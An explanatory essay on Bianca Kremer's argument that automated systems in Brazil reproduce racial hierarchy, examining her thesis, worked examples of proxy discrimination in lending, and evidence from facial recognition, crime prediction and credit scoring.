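# Bianca Kremer on algorithmic racism in Brazil

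## Kremer's work and the background to it

Bianca Kremer is a Brazilian legal scholar who argues that automated systems reproduce, reinforce and hide the country's racial hierarchy while appearing racially neutral. She says Brazilian law is poorly equipped to prevent this because it rests on the same supposed neutrality.

Kremer makes the case at greatest length in her doctoral thesis at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio), *Direito e tecnologia em pespectiva amefricana* ("Law and technology in Amefrican perspective"; Corrêa, 2021). Corrêa is her last surname, but her other writings appear under Kremer. "Amefrican" comes from Lélia Gonzalez, a Black Brazilian thinker who wrote of an experience of oppression and resistance that Black and Indigenous peoples share across the Americas. Kremer uses "algorithmic racism" to mean the reproduction of racial hierarchy by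 automated systems. The phrase comes from the researcher Tarcízio Silva, who told the news outlet Brasil de Fato that it does not mean software has a will of its own.

The thesis is a work of legal theory. Kremer asks what Brazilian law can and cannot recognize when a learning algorithm harms someone, and whether such algorithms help to shut Black people out of decisions about their own lives. She says at the outset that she does not aim at a deep technical analysis of artificial intelligence.

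### Career and writings

Kremer came to the subject from constitutional and private law. She earned a law degree from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro in 2013 and a master's from the Fluminense Federal University in 2016, and spent part of 2016 as a visiting fellow at Leiden University in the Netherlands. The European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. Brazil had only scattered, sector-specific rules, and the bill that became its general data protection law, the LGPD, was moving slowly through Congress. After returning to Brazil, she read intensively about race relations and took part in the Black movement while she studied technology law.

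Kremer writes in her thesis that three foreign cases sharpened the question. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that scored how dangerous offenders were in the United States, gave markedly higher scores to ethnic minorities. Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that facial-recognition software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. The photo app FaceApp had a filter called "hot" that lightened users' skin, which the company apologised for and described as a side effect of its neural network. Kremer was not satisfied with such explanations and set out to ask what made people believe that technology was neutral.

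Kremer has taught since 2021 at IDP, a private law school and research institute in Brasília. Her October 2023 entry in Lattes (2023), Brazil's national database of academic CVs, also lists a visiting post at the Fundação Getúlio Vargas in Rio and a project at PUC-Rio on reducing racial bias in Brazilian AI. That project won a Google inclusion research award in 2022, so some of the backing for her work has come from a company in online search, one of the industries her thesis examines. Data for Black Lives (D4BL), an American organisation of activists and researchers, made her a fellow to study the economic losses that algorithmic racism causes in Brazil. D4BL's *Bianca Kremer*, an undated profile, lists her as an assistant professor and project leader at IDP.

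She has also held a seat on CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which issues guidelines and recommendations on internet use and oversees the registration of .br addresses. The committee is neither a state agency nor a non-governmental organisation. Government, business, academia and non-profits share its 21 seats, according to a voters' guide by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2026), a coalition of 43 digital-rights and academic groups. Members are unpaid. Organisations in the non-profit, or "third", sector elect the four members who represent it.

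Kremer was one of those four in 2024, according to the list of members in CGI.br's *4a Coletânea de artigos*, a collection on gender, race and diversity in internet governance. Her travel report, *Relatório de Participação em Viagem Internacional* (Kremer, 2025), gives the committee's term as 2024 to 2026 and names data protection as one of its priorities. She still held the seat on 19 June 2026, when she attended a meeting as a member, according to CGI.br's minutes (*Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026*, 2026). Voting for the seat's next three-year term was then set for 9 to 13 November.

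Her main writings on race and technology are these:

- 2019: "A mulher negra como não ser no ambiente cibernético", a book chapter on Black women online, whom the title calls "non-being".
- 2020: "LGPD em vigor: por que racializar a proteção de dados é tão importante?", an article in the legal news outlet JOTA on why data protection should take account of race.
- 2021: the doctoral thesis, which covers surveillance, credit scoring, search engines and digital platforms.
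- 2022: "Discriminações do sistema de pontuação de crédito", a book chapter on credit scoring, gender and race.
- 2022: "Inteligência artificial e discriminação", a journal article with R. S. Costa on facial recognition and the protection of vulnerable groups.
- 2023: "Racismo Algorítmico", a text for CESeC, a research centre on public security in Rio de Janeiro.

In 2023, Kremer's Lattes entry listed a book, *Algoritmos, Vieses Raciais e o Direito* ("Algorithms, Racial Biases and the Law"), as in press with Lumen Juris. It does not appear to have come out since, so her thesis remains the fullest statement of her position.

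### Structural racism and the myth of racial democracy

Structural racism is racism built into the ordinary working of institutions and markets, and it does not require racist intent. Suppose a firm fills its senior posts with acquaintances its managers recommend. If the managers are white and most of the people they know are white, the senior staff can stay white for a generation without anyone in the firm wanting that.

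According to the official figures Kremer uses, Black people make up 56.2% of Brazil's population but hold 29.9% of managerial posts. A Brazilian who is not Black is therefore about three times as likely to be a manager. "Black" here means people who describe themselves to the statistics office as *preto* (black) or *pardo* (brown).

The gap alone does not show what caused it. Schooling, region, age and inherited wealth all affect who becomes a manager, and an economist would want to separate their effects from discrimination in hiring. This distinction matters less to someone who holds the structural view, because schools and inheritance are among the institutions that view is about. But it does matter for remedies, because a rule against biased hiring will not do much about a shortage of good schools, and a legislator cannot tell from the two percentages alone which problem to address.

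This conflicts with the myth of racial democracy, the old and rather flattering belief that Brazil's mixed population lives largely free of racial discrimination. The belief has some basis, since Brazil had no counterpart to the segregation laws of the American South after it abolished slavery in 1888, and its people really are mixed. It is easy to conclude from this that any remaining inequality must be a matter of class. The managerial figures do not refute the class explanation by themselves, but they make it hard to treat race as a side issue, because class and colour overlap so heavily.

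Kremer studies how the myth affects the law. In the thesis she describes an "efficient belief" in the neutrality of both law and technology. She argues that in Brazil this belief is reinforced by the myth and by what Gonzalez called racism by denial, which persists because its existence is denied. Under these conditions, she writes, attempts to tackle racial inequality by regulating technology remain hollow. This might happen because a legislator who thinks race makes little difference in Brazil has no reason to make a bank count its refusals by race. Software will then look fair to that legislator simply because it doesn't collect applicants' race.

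### How software can sort by race without recording it

Whether such software is fair depends on how it works. An algorithm, in the broad sense, is any sequence of instructions for carrying out a task. In her thesis, Kremer gives cake recipes and flat-pack furniture manuals as examples. In a conventional program, a person writes the rule, such as "refuse anyone with an unpaid debt". In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples and a procedure for extracting a rule from them.

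A lender, for example, can train a program on its records of past loans, which show what it knew about each applicant at the time (income, age, postcode and so on) and how the loan ended. The program starts with more or less arbitrary weights on those items and uses them to predict who defaulted. It then compares the predictions with what happened, adjusts the weights to reduce the error a little, and repeats the process many times. The resulting formula estimates the risk of default for a new application. If past borrowers from a certain postcode defaulted more often, and nothing else in the records accounts for it, the weight on that postcode goes up, even if no one decided that it should count against applicants.

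People still make choices at every stage, such as which records to use, what counts as a bad outcome and how much risk is too much. Kremer similarly writes that developers set many of the operating parameters and users configure them, and that in doing so they favour some values and interests over others. The formula can also be no better a guide than the records. If the past was unequal, the patterns the procedure finds will include that inequality, and it cannot distinguish patterns that reflect injustice from those that do not.

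Opacity is the difficulty of finding out how an automated system reached its result. It arises partly because firms keep their formulas secret, and partly because a formula with thousands of weights may predict well without yielding a reason that a person could understand and dispute. Rejected applicants see only their own result, not the many other decisions that would show a pattern. Ricci and Torres (2022) started their interview with Kremer from her earlier statement that opacity, along with difficulties in training these technologies, can reinforce inequality and structural racism.

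A proxy is a variable that gives a system information about race even though the system never records race. Postcodes are the usual example, because people of different races often live in different places. An invented case shows how much a single proxy can affect lending. Five hundred Black and five hundred white people apply for loans, and they live in two districts of 500 applicants each. District A has 400 of the Black applicants and district B has 100. In the past, 12% of borrowers in A and 6% in B defaulted, so the lender refuses everyone in A and accepts everyone in B. The example assumes that this year's applicants would default at the same rates as past borrowers.

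| | District A | District B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| White applicants | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Would default | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Would repay | 440 | 470 | 910 |
| Decision | all refused | all accepted | 500 refused |

The lender has refused 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones, and its files have no field for race. Of the 500 people it refused, 440 would have repaid.

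If Black and white borrowers within each district default at the same rate, the racial gap in refusals is much larger than the gap in risk. Of the 500 Black applicants, 54 would default (48 in A and 6 in B), compared with 36 of the 500 white applicants (12 in A and 24 in B). Those rates are 10.8% and 7.2%, so the Black applicants as a group are one and a half times as risky, but the lender refuses them four times as often. This happens because the rule refuses everyone in A and no one in B, even though the difference in risk between the two districts is modest.

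The disparity remains among applicants who would have repaid the loan. The lender refuses 352 of the 446 Black applicants in this group (79%) and 88 of the 464 white applicants (19%).

All of this can happen without malice or even a mistake. If the lender loses money whenever more than, say, 10% of a group defaults, refusing district A is a sensible business decision. It lowers defaults from 9% of all applicants to 6% of those accepted. Forbidding the use of race would not help, because the lender does not use it. Someone would have to find out the applicants' race and count them to discover the split of 80% and 20%.

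The natural remedy is for the lender to collect better information. With each applicant's income and employment history, it could identify many of the 440 who would have repaid, and it would have a commercial reason to do so. This would reduce the number of needless refusals. It is less clear whether it would also narrow the gap between Black and white applicants, because the new variables may also be proxies for race. Black people hold 29.9% of managerial posts in Brazil, so a job title carries a good deal of information about race.

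Once the lender refuses everyone in district A, it also collects no new repayment data there, so the 12% figure stays in its files even if the district grows richer and its residents become good borrowers.

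## Why Kremer calls it racism and not technical error

An engineer could look over the lender's rule and find no mistake in it. Kremer also has a claim about cases where companies do admit a fault, such as FaceApp's skin-lightening filter. She thinks "error" is the wrong name for those too. In her thesis, which she signed as Corrêa, the argument runs through the introduction and a long chapter on racial bias in law and technology. Put as a list, it has five steps:

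1. Lawyers present the law as neutral, and technologists present software as neutral. Lawyers appeal to formal equality (the same rules for everyone) and technologists appeal to mathematics.
2. Both work with a standard person, such as "the citizen" or "the user". They modelled this person on white people's experience without saying so.
3. Brazilians find this hard to see because the country habitually denies that it is racist.
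4. Systems that assume the standard person therefore sort people by race, whether or not anyone intends it.
5. When companies and officials call the results design errors or side effects, they leave the standard person in place, and the next system starts from it again.

Black Brazilians harmed by such a system face what Kremer calls a double challenge. The technology reproduces racism, and the legal institutions that should offer a remedy have long overlooked violence against Black people.

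Kremer takes most of these steps from other thinkers. Her own contribution lies mainly in where she applies them.

### The standard person in law

Brazilian lawyers call the holder of rights and duties the *sujeito de direito*, or legal subject, a figure with no colour, sex or income. Kremer argues that jurists devised this figure while ignoring much of the population, so it fits some people far better than others. Many lawyers would count its neutrality as a merit, since it puts a banker and a maid under the same rules of contract. Legal language is one of Kremer's examples. The drafters of the 2002 Civil Code wanted rules that were simple to apply, but Brazil still had more than 11 million people aged 15 or over who could not read. The illiteracy rate among Black Brazilians was more than twice the white rate.

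Kremer takes the vocabulary for this argument from Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonialism. He divided the colonial world by race into a zone of being, where people count as fully human, and a zone of non-being, where they do not. People in the zone of being also suffer injustice, but they can usually contest it through rules and negotiation, whereas violence is the norm in the zone of non-being.

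The jurist Thula Pires, who introduced Kremer to Lélia Gonzalez's work and sat on her thesis committee, applies this division to law. For Pires, the law does not protect people in the zone of non-being, and they also lack the standing to argue about what it should protect. This is why Kremer distrusts the usual complaint that Brazil has good laws but enforces them poorly, since saying that someone's rights "failed to take effect" assumes that the people who wrote those rights had that person in mind.

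One of Kremer's examples is Rennan da Penha, a DJ who created the largest funk party in Rio de Janeiro. He went to prison in 2019 after an appeal court sentenced him to six years and eight months for association with drug trafficking. The case file called him the "DJ of bandits" and treated his party as a way of selling drugs. The Supreme Court refused two petitions for his release before it granted a third. Prosecutors also accused him of warning traffickers about police movements by WhatsApp, so the case does not prove that race decided the verdict. It is better evidence that a court file can present a low opinion of a Black neighbourhood's music as fact.

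The psychologist Cida Bento explains why white professionals might not notice their own standard. She uses "whiteness" to mean white people's position as the unnamed norm. She argues that white people protect this position through a "narcissistic pact", an unspoken and largely unconscious alliance to keep quiet about race. She takes the word "narcissistic" from Freud, who linked self-love to self-preservation and to aversion towards whatever is different.

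Kremer sees the pact at work when a new law appears. The law regulates conduct and addresses a universal subject, and scholars and judges then read it as neutral. Almost every modern statute fits this description, and equal wording has advantages, but she objects that lawyers tend to examine only the wording.

### Racism by denial, in society and in software

Gonzalez took the idea of denial from psychoanalysis, where it means that a person voices a repressed wish while denying that it is theirs. She thought Brazilian society treats its racism this way.

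Gonzalez contrasted it with the open racism of societies that the English and their descendants colonised, where anyone with Black ancestors counted as Black and white people kept the groups apart. Spain and Portugal ranked people in their colonies so rigidly that white people stayed on top without formal segregation. Their descendants could later celebrate racial mixture without changing the ranking. Gonzalez mimics a Brazilian who says that racism is an American thing and then praises a Black doctor as so cultured and fine-featured that he "doesn't even look black".

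Kremer concludes that racism in Brazil does not require intent, and she extends Gonzalez's idea to machine learning. People choose the examples a program learns from. A neural network may need hundreds of thousands of pictures to recognise a stop sign in fog or rain, and it will do badly with whatever the pictures leave out. Machine learning still seems neutral because it is close to statistics, so companies and ministries can conveniently say "it's only statistics".

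Kremer is less careful about fairness. She reports a common definition, on which an algorithm is fair if its results do not depend on sensitive traits such as race, and then asks whether making those traits invisible just repeats the law's formal equality. But hiding a trait does not make the results independent of it. The lender in the earlier example hid race completely, yet its refusals still depended heavily on race, so it would fail the definition. Her objection works well against lenders who simply delete the race column, but not against the definition, which she could use against the same lenders.

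Tarcízio Silva, who coined the term "algorithmic racism", describes a double opacity in which dominant accounts of technology leave out both its social side and race. He builds on Bento and the philosopher Charles Mills, who wrote of a "white ignorance" that actively resists correction and passes for knowledge. Mills thought this ignorance had structural causes but was not inevitable.

The American scholar Safiya Noble argues that "algorithmic oppression" is part of the basic workings of the web, and that Google steers search towards its own profits. Kremer needs an explanation like this, based on profit, because denial can explain why a company fails to see a harmful result but not why it might keep one it has seen.

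### Private law and speaking for oneself

Kremer wrote that Brazilian legal scholars were producing more and more work on race but very little on race and technology together. She brings both subjects into private law, which covers contracts, property and personal rights, and particularly into its idea of autonomy. In private law, autonomy means a person's power to regulate their own interests, financial or otherwise.

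Brazil's "civil-constitutional" school had already tried to make this field more humane by reading the Civil Code in light of the constitution. Its slogan is that *being* should come before *having*. Kremer was trained in this tradition but thinks it does not go far enough, because if the law recognises only some people as fully human, putting being before having mostly helps those people.

Kremer borrows another idea of autonomy from the psychoanalyst Neusa Santos Souza, for whom one way to exercise autonomy is to have an account of oneself. Gonzalez had observed that others speak about Black Brazilians in the third person, as adults do about a small child in the room. Kremer combines these ideas and warns that machine learning can make this worse. A profile describes a person based on patterns found in similar people. If a woman's score falls because of how her neighbours behaved, somebody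 else's account of her has replaced her own, even before anyone refuses her anything.

Profiling also applies ready-made descriptions to white people, and Kremer accepts that opacity affects everyone. But she argues that there is a specifically racial harm because the ready-made description of Black people is older than the software and much worse. She cites work by Joaze Bernardino-Costa and Ramón Grosfoguel on how a Black person can be highly visible and still not be seen as an individual, because onlookers assume they already know what that person is like.

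Kremer proposes a solution based on Amefricanity, Gonzalez's idea of an experience shared by the descendants of enslaved Africans and the Indigenous peoples of the Americas. It is a claim about knowledge as well as identity, namely that what these groups learned by surviving colonial rule is a basis for understanding society, and that European experience is not the standard for everyone else's. Kremer wants lawyers to rethink autonomy from that starting point.

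### "Bias" or "racism"

Even so, the thesis's subtitle contains the phrase "racial biases", and Kremer defends the word "bias" in a long footnote. In *Data Feminism*, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein had criticised "bias", "ethics" and "transparency" as terms that can help keep power where it is. Kremer replies that specialists already use "bias" to denounce the harm technology does, and that it means a disproportionate tendency for or against something, always within a social setting. She concedes that people can weaken its meaning to little more than "opinion", and promises not to use it that way. Later in the thesis she writes that the problem cannot be reduced to "system error" or "algorithmic biases", so she uses "bias" to describe a pattern but does not accept it as the explanation.

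The case for the word "bias" is stronger than Kremer allows when she calls it a euphemism. In *Enviesamento em sistemas de inteligência artificial e seus reflexos no direito*, an article on biased AI and its consequences for lawyers, Cinthia Freitas (2025) defends a statement she made with Barddal in 2019 that computers have no preferences and that a correctly designed predictive model will be impartial. Freitas, an engineer who teaches law in Curitiba, stresses the words "correctly designed", which require both the data and the algorithm to be free of bias.

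On this view, bias can be measured. Freitas takes an example from a book by Tobias Baer, in which a bank's model gives each of 10,000 customers a 5% chance of default. The bank should expect 500 defaults, but 1,000 customers default because the model underestimates the risk by half for holders of one country's passport. Anyone with the repayment records could find and correct this fault.

Freitas lists more than a dozen kinds of bias, and they call for different repairs:

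- **Too few examples of a group.** Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of face images and 86.2% of another. The obvious repair is to collect more images of darker-skinned people.
- **Stereotypes in the source text.** Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 how to remove a language model's link between "receptionist" and "female" while keeping the one between "queen" and "female".
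- **Inconsistent labels.** If the people who label the data disagree about what they see, they need better instructions, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Freitas's list suggests an objection to the word "racism", though she does not object to it herself. If all these faults share one name, an engineer can't tell from the name which to repair. Baer adds that even a biased algorithm may do less harm than the human judgement it replaces.

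Kremer is open to the objection that her explanations combine different causes. She told Ricci and Torres in 2022 that face recognition errs more often on Black faces because white people produce it. In the same answer she said that Brazil buys systems from the global north and uses them on different faces. Elsewhere in the interview she said that platforms exclude people whose presence brings in little money. These explanations may all be true, but a more diverse team working with the same photographs would probably get much the same errors, and better photographs would not change the advertising business.

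Kremer would reply that the engineer's list does not go back far enough in explaining the errors. One of Freitas's entries is "out-group homogeneity bias", which arises because people see more variety in their own group than in others. If developers leave a minority out of the training data, the program becomes worse at telling its members apart. This is very close to what Kremer says about Black people going unseen as individuals. The engineering remedy is to add photographs, while Kremer is concerned with why they were missing and why nobody checked before the product went on sale.

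She also points to how companies respond to complaints, saying they develop first, release next, and correct later only if they really have to. Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas in 2015, and by 2018 Google's solution was to stop the program from recognising gorillas at all. After Noble published an article on pornography in the search results for "black girls", she found that it no longer led those results but still did for Latina and Asian women.

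That argument was still current in November 2026, when Folha de S.Paulo published *Racismo algorítmico é falha estrutural, não técnica, afirmam pesquisadoras* (2026) ("Algorithmic racism is a structural failure, not a technical one, say researchers"). The article reports the views of two Brazilian organisations, the research and advocacy collective Desvelar and the Instituto da Hora, a non-profit that the computer scientist Nina da Hora founded in 2020. Kremer's thesis takes its definition of an algorithm from one of da Hora's videos.

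Both organisations say such failures result from how companies produce technology and are not isolated errors. Large technology companies usually answer that more data and testing will fix the failures. Desvelar found that Google had stopped showing suggestions in Brazil for searches such as "Black women are" without improving the results.

The strongest support for Kremer is Freitas's concession that a system can be accurate and still reproduce an unjust society, in which case its accuracy hides the bias. The engineer then has no error to correct, because the model has correctly learned a pattern that discrimination helped to create. When the data are just incomplete, "error" is a fair description, though it may not be the whole explanation.

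### What would count against her

An unequal result does not show a structural cause. Kremer worked from published research, official statistics and news reports, and news reports are a poor guide to how often something happens. A list of racist failures leaves out the systems that worked and the failures that harmed white people. To know whether errors harm one racial group more than another, researchers would have to pick systems without knowing their results and then test them all.

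Scarce data can also produce a racial gap even when the developers aren't racist. If a group is a small share of the population, a random sample will contain few of its members, and the program will learn less about them. This explanation is weaker in Brazil, where a random sample would have a Black majority. If a system sold there was trained mostly on white faces, its makers either used other countries' data or collected Brazilian data very unevenly. Neither choice shows intent, but the makers could have chosen differently.

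The idea of racism by denial risks being impossible to disprove, because if denying racism is a symptom of racism, anyone who disagrees with Kremer confirms her theory. It is easier to test as a prediction about behaviour, namely that institutions calling themselves neutral will avoid collecting figures that could prove them wrong and will fix racial faults more slowly than comparable non-racial ones.

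That version could be false. Evidence that companies fix faults that hurt Black users as quickly as faults that hurt white users would count against it. The wider structural claim would be much weaker if better data closed a racial gap and the gap stayed closed in later products from the same industry. Neither result would refute the argument that an accurate system can reproduce an unjust society, because that argument does not depend on errors.

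In 2024 a news site used a tool from the design company Canva to extend a photograph of Gonzalez beyond its edges, and the tool added lines of cocaine to the table in front of her. The employee preparing the post told Folha de S.Paulo that she tried photographs of white people and did not get the same result. Comparing photographs of people of different races is the right test, but a few attempts cannot rule out chance or some other difference between the pictures. Canva said it could no longer reconstruct what had happened.

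Folha de S.Paulo also reports that a study has proposed calling the problem "computational epistemicide". Epistemicide means the destruction of a people's knowledge, and the philosopher Sueli Carneiro used the word to describe how Brazilian institutions discredit Black people as knowers. Applying the term to computing would shift attention from how a system treats Black people to whose knowledge went into it. This is close to what Kremer wants from Amefricanity, and it covers cases that error rates miss. For example, a camera could recognise every face equally well and still use a list of suspects that the police alone decided. But a claim of epistemicide is harder to test than an error rate, because a critic would have to say what knowledge is missing and what the system would do differently with it.

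## The evidence from policing, credit, platforms and work

### Whom the police arrest

In her thesis, Kremer calls facial recognition the most prominent of the surveillance tools that Brazil uses on its Black population. She places it in a history that began with slaveholders controlling the movements of the people they enslaved. As more of those people became free, the state took over that control, with criminal codes in 1830 and 1890 that made vagrancy an offence. For the 2014 World Cup, the federal government built a network of police command centres with the help of large technology companies. Police officially began using facial recognition in 2019.

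It has spread quickly since. *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (2025), a national survey by the research centre CESeC and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU), lists 337 active projects that could put 81 million Brazilians under surveillance.

Kremer's main evidence is a count by the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network that monitors policing. The network found that 90.5% of the people police arrested through facial recognition in 2019 were Black. Yamaguti and Kominek add in *Racialidade(s), tecnologia(s) e vulnerabilidade(s)* that it recorded 151 arrests between March and October of that year. The 90.5% figure has been repeated for years, and a rounded version appeared in the headline of Bonde's *Levantamento aponta que 90% dos presos por reconhecimento facial são negros* (2026), a news story from November.

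The 90.5% figure is less reliable than its wide use suggests. No whole number of people out of 151 comes to 90.5% (136 would be 90.1% and 137 would be 90.7%), so the percentage must cover only some of the arrests, presumably those where the monitors could establish the person's race. It also needs to be compared with a baseline. Black people make up about 56% of the population and, as Yamaguti and Kominek note, made up 69.1% of prisoners in 2023. But the arrests came from only five states, and national averages may not describe them well. In Bahia, for example, about four in five residents are Black.

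The count also doesn't separate mistaken arrests from correct ones, and many of those arrested were presumably the people police were looking for. It is decent evidence that the burden of these cameras falls mostly on Black people, but it gives no indication of how often the software is wrong.

Kremer argues that facial recognition mistakes fall on a group the police already target. She told Ricci and Torres that even when the technology misses, it is hitting someone. The evidence for this is thinner but tends to support her. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that CESeC found 24 cases between 2019 and April 2025 in which it says the systems failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March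 2026. da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, counts at least eight and says that all eight people were Black. Nobody knows how many mistakes went unnoticed, so these counts cannot give an error rate.

da Hora also reports that 81% of unjust arrests from photographic recognition in Rio de Janeiro involved Black people. That figure needs some care, because "photographic recognition" in Brazil often means a witness looking through a police album, with no software involved.

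One of Kremer's own cases shows that facial recognition can go wrong in ways besides the matching. In July 2019 the Rio police stopped a woman on the Copacabana seafront because the system had wrongly matched her to a wanted criminal. The criminal had already been in prison for four years but was still on the wanted list, an error that better training photographs would not have fixed.

Accuracy and targeting are separate problems. Suppose 100,000 people pass a set of cameras in a day, half of them Black and half white, and the system raises a false alarm for one white person in 10,000 and one Black person in 1,000. Police will wrongly stop 5 white people and 50 Black people. If engineers then reduce the Black rate to match the white one, but police move the cameras to an area where 80% of passers-by are Black, 8 of the 10 false alarms will still be for Black people. The repair spares many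 people a wrongful stop, but a Black resident of the city is still more likely than a white one to be wrongly stopped.

### Why the software errs more on some faces

Kremer claims that face recognition fails more often on Black faces because white people make it. Checking that claim requires some idea of how the software works. It finds a face in an image, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a list of numbers (512 in the system da Hora describes). It then calculates how similar that list is to one from a stored photograph and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer of the people police want, so whoever sets it is choosing between kinds of error. A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups, according to the review of earlier research in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal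 LLMs* (2026).

The most widely quoted error rates in this debate come from a test of programs that guess a person's sex. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* reports these as errors made when systems tried to "identify" people. In her thesis, Kremer distinguishes checking a face against one photograph, searching for it among many, guessing traits such as age or sex, and reading emotions. Only searching among many resembles what a police camera does.

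The better evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers in 2019. According to Yamaguti and Kominek's summary, false positives, where the software matches two different people, were roughly 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. These errors get innocent people stopped, so Kremer is right on the basic fact.

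NIST's results by country count against Kremer's explanation based on the programmers' skin colour, but they don't refute it. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show the large gap between Asian and white faces. This suggests that the place of development matters, most likely because developers train on the photographs available to them. Kremer's other explanation, that Brazil buys systems from the global north and uses them on different faces, fits this result rather better. NIST also found that a few very accurate search algorithms had no detectable racial gap in false positives. If some firms can close the gap, it is at least partly fixable, and police forces can choose not to buy a worse product.

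It would help to know which products Brazilian forces buy and how they perform on Brazilians. According to O Jacaré, the 2025 survey's researchers complain of missing technical standards and little transparency. Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026), in *UFPR-PEs*, have now tested a widely used type of model on Brazilian faces. They took videos of 5,103 elected politicians, whose race is on record because candidates declare it to the electoral authorities, and sorted 547,519 images by difficulty. The model had to match each politician to one of 70,861 official portraits. Its first choice was correct for 99.97% of the easy images and 98.97% of the medium ones, and accuracy was close to perfect for every racial group. On the hard images, about 5% of the total, it was correct only 19.1% of the time. On these, it was most accurate for white politicians, followed by Black and *pardo* politicians,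 whose results were very similar, and least accurate for those in the census categories "yellow" (of East Asian descent) and Indigenous.

Street cameras produce many bad images, so a gap that appears only in bad images is still a problem for the police. But the test could hide part of the gap, because Diano and colleagues classed images as "hard" when the software gave them low scores for similarity to the official portrait. If the software tends to give Black faces lower scores in general, more of their images will end up in the hard group, and comparisons within each group will miss this. The researchers also tested only one model. When they allowed for people who might not be among the portraits, which is closer to police work, the order changed and Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy.

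Tests at the University of Campinas (Unicamp) are relevant to whether a different design would help. Nina da Hora, who is based there, reports in *Estudo brasileiro examina falhas dos sistemas atuais de reconhecimento facial* (2026) that three AI architectures all failed on the same faces. The cause could be similar training photographs, poor images of those people, or something in the method that all three share, but not one badly designed program.

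Da Hora blames the method itself, in which software replaces a face with a list of numbers and an institution trusts the list over the person. In her view, equal error rates would not fix this. In *Desvendando vieses em IA*, Lisboa, Passos and Ferreira find that the bias comes from data with a racist history and that the algorithm's structure is not inherently racist or sexist. Error rates can't settle this disagreement, because da Hora would object even to a system that made no errors. Her argument does account for an institution's trust in the software, which accuracy figures leave out. For example, when Robert Williams told a Detroit police officer that he was not the man in the picture, the officer answered that the computer said he was.

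### Predicting crime

In 2021 the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian security think tank, invited applications for free trials of CrimeRadar, a tool for predicting where and when crimes would happen. It suspended the offer the same year after civil-society groups complained that they could not tell what data the tool used or where the data came from. Yamaguti and Kominek take the case from Kremer's 2023 text for CESeC, which she wrote with Thallita Lima and Pablo Nunes, who had also published the 90.5% figure.

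Police record more crime where they patrol more, so a program that learns from their records may send them back to the same streets. CrimeRadar did not progress far enough to show whether this would happen, so it is evidence of opacity and of what public pressure can do, but not of a racial effect.

ProPublica was able to examine the results of COMPAS, the American score that helped to prompt Kremer's thesis, by following people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who were not charged with a new crime within two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were charged, it had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as lower risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its ratings were equally reliable for both groups, since about six in ten people rated higher risk were charged with new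 crimes, whatever their race.

Both sides' figures were correct. When one group has a higher rate of new charges than the other, an imperfect score cannot be equally reliable for both groups and make each kind of error equally often in both. Someone has to decide which sort of equality matters more. This is good support for Kremer's view that a formula contains value judgements. It also means that unequal error rates alone do not show that the developer was careless.

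### Credit scores

Private companies called credit bureaus give Brazilians a score, usually between 1 and 1,000, that estimates how likely they are to pay what they owe. Until 2011 the bureaus mostly recorded failures to pay, such as unpaid debts and bounced cheques. A law that year let them record successful payments as well, but only for people who signed up, and about 15 million did. In 2019 Congress changed the rule to include everyone unless they ask to leave, aiming to reach 120 million people. Paying a credit card, mortgage or electricity bill on time can now improve a person's score.

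Lenders have a reasonable case for including bill payments in credit records. A cleaner who has never had a loan but has paid the electricity bill for ten years used to have no record a bank could check, and now she has one. Supporters of the change also expected fewer defaults and cheaper loans. In principle, it should appeal to anyone worried about exclusion.

Kremer thinks the register is more of a burden than a benefit for marginalised people, partly because of the use of proxies. An address can be a proxy for race, as the earlier example of the two districts showed. During the pandemic in 2020, two bureaus, Boa Vista and Serasa Experian, introduced indexes of financial vulnerability. Boa Vista's took account of people's addresses and the kind of work they did. The bureaus did not explain how much each item counted.

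She also objects to judging people by others who resemble them. She gives the example of a careful teenager whose family pays more for car insurance because other teenagers crash. All insurance and lending do this to some extent, but Kremer considers it worse when the group's record reflects centuries of exclusion from paid work and property. She considers gender as well as race. Women head 47.5% of Brazilian households, and 57% of those women are not white, so refusing them credit may also affect children and other relatives.

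None of this measures the effects of credit scores. White Brazilians earn 31% more than Black Brazilians in the survey Kremer cites, so a racial gap in scores would be unsurprising even if every bureau treated people with the same income alike. To find out whether race matters beyond income, a researcher would compare Black and white people with the same income and payment history. Kremer cites no Brazilian study that does this, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one. She answers with the scholar Molefi Asante's line that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That is fair, but the bureaus' secrecy is consistent with a small gap as well as a large one.

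Controlling for income also has a drawback, because it hides any harm that discrimination did by lowering someone's income. Comparing repayment might be more useful. Among people with a score of 600, for example, if Black borrowers repay more often than white ones, the score underrates them and the bureau has a fault to correct. If both groups repay equally often, the score is accurate and Kremer's complaint is about the inequality behind it, which no change to the formula would remove.

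Congress could have asked for figures of this kind in the 2019 law, which required the Central Bank to report on the results within two years, with emphasis on the margin between what banks pay to borrow money and what they charge to lend it. The article that orders the report does not mention race. Kremer's account of racism by denial would predict such an omission, although a legislator interested in interest rates might also have left race out.

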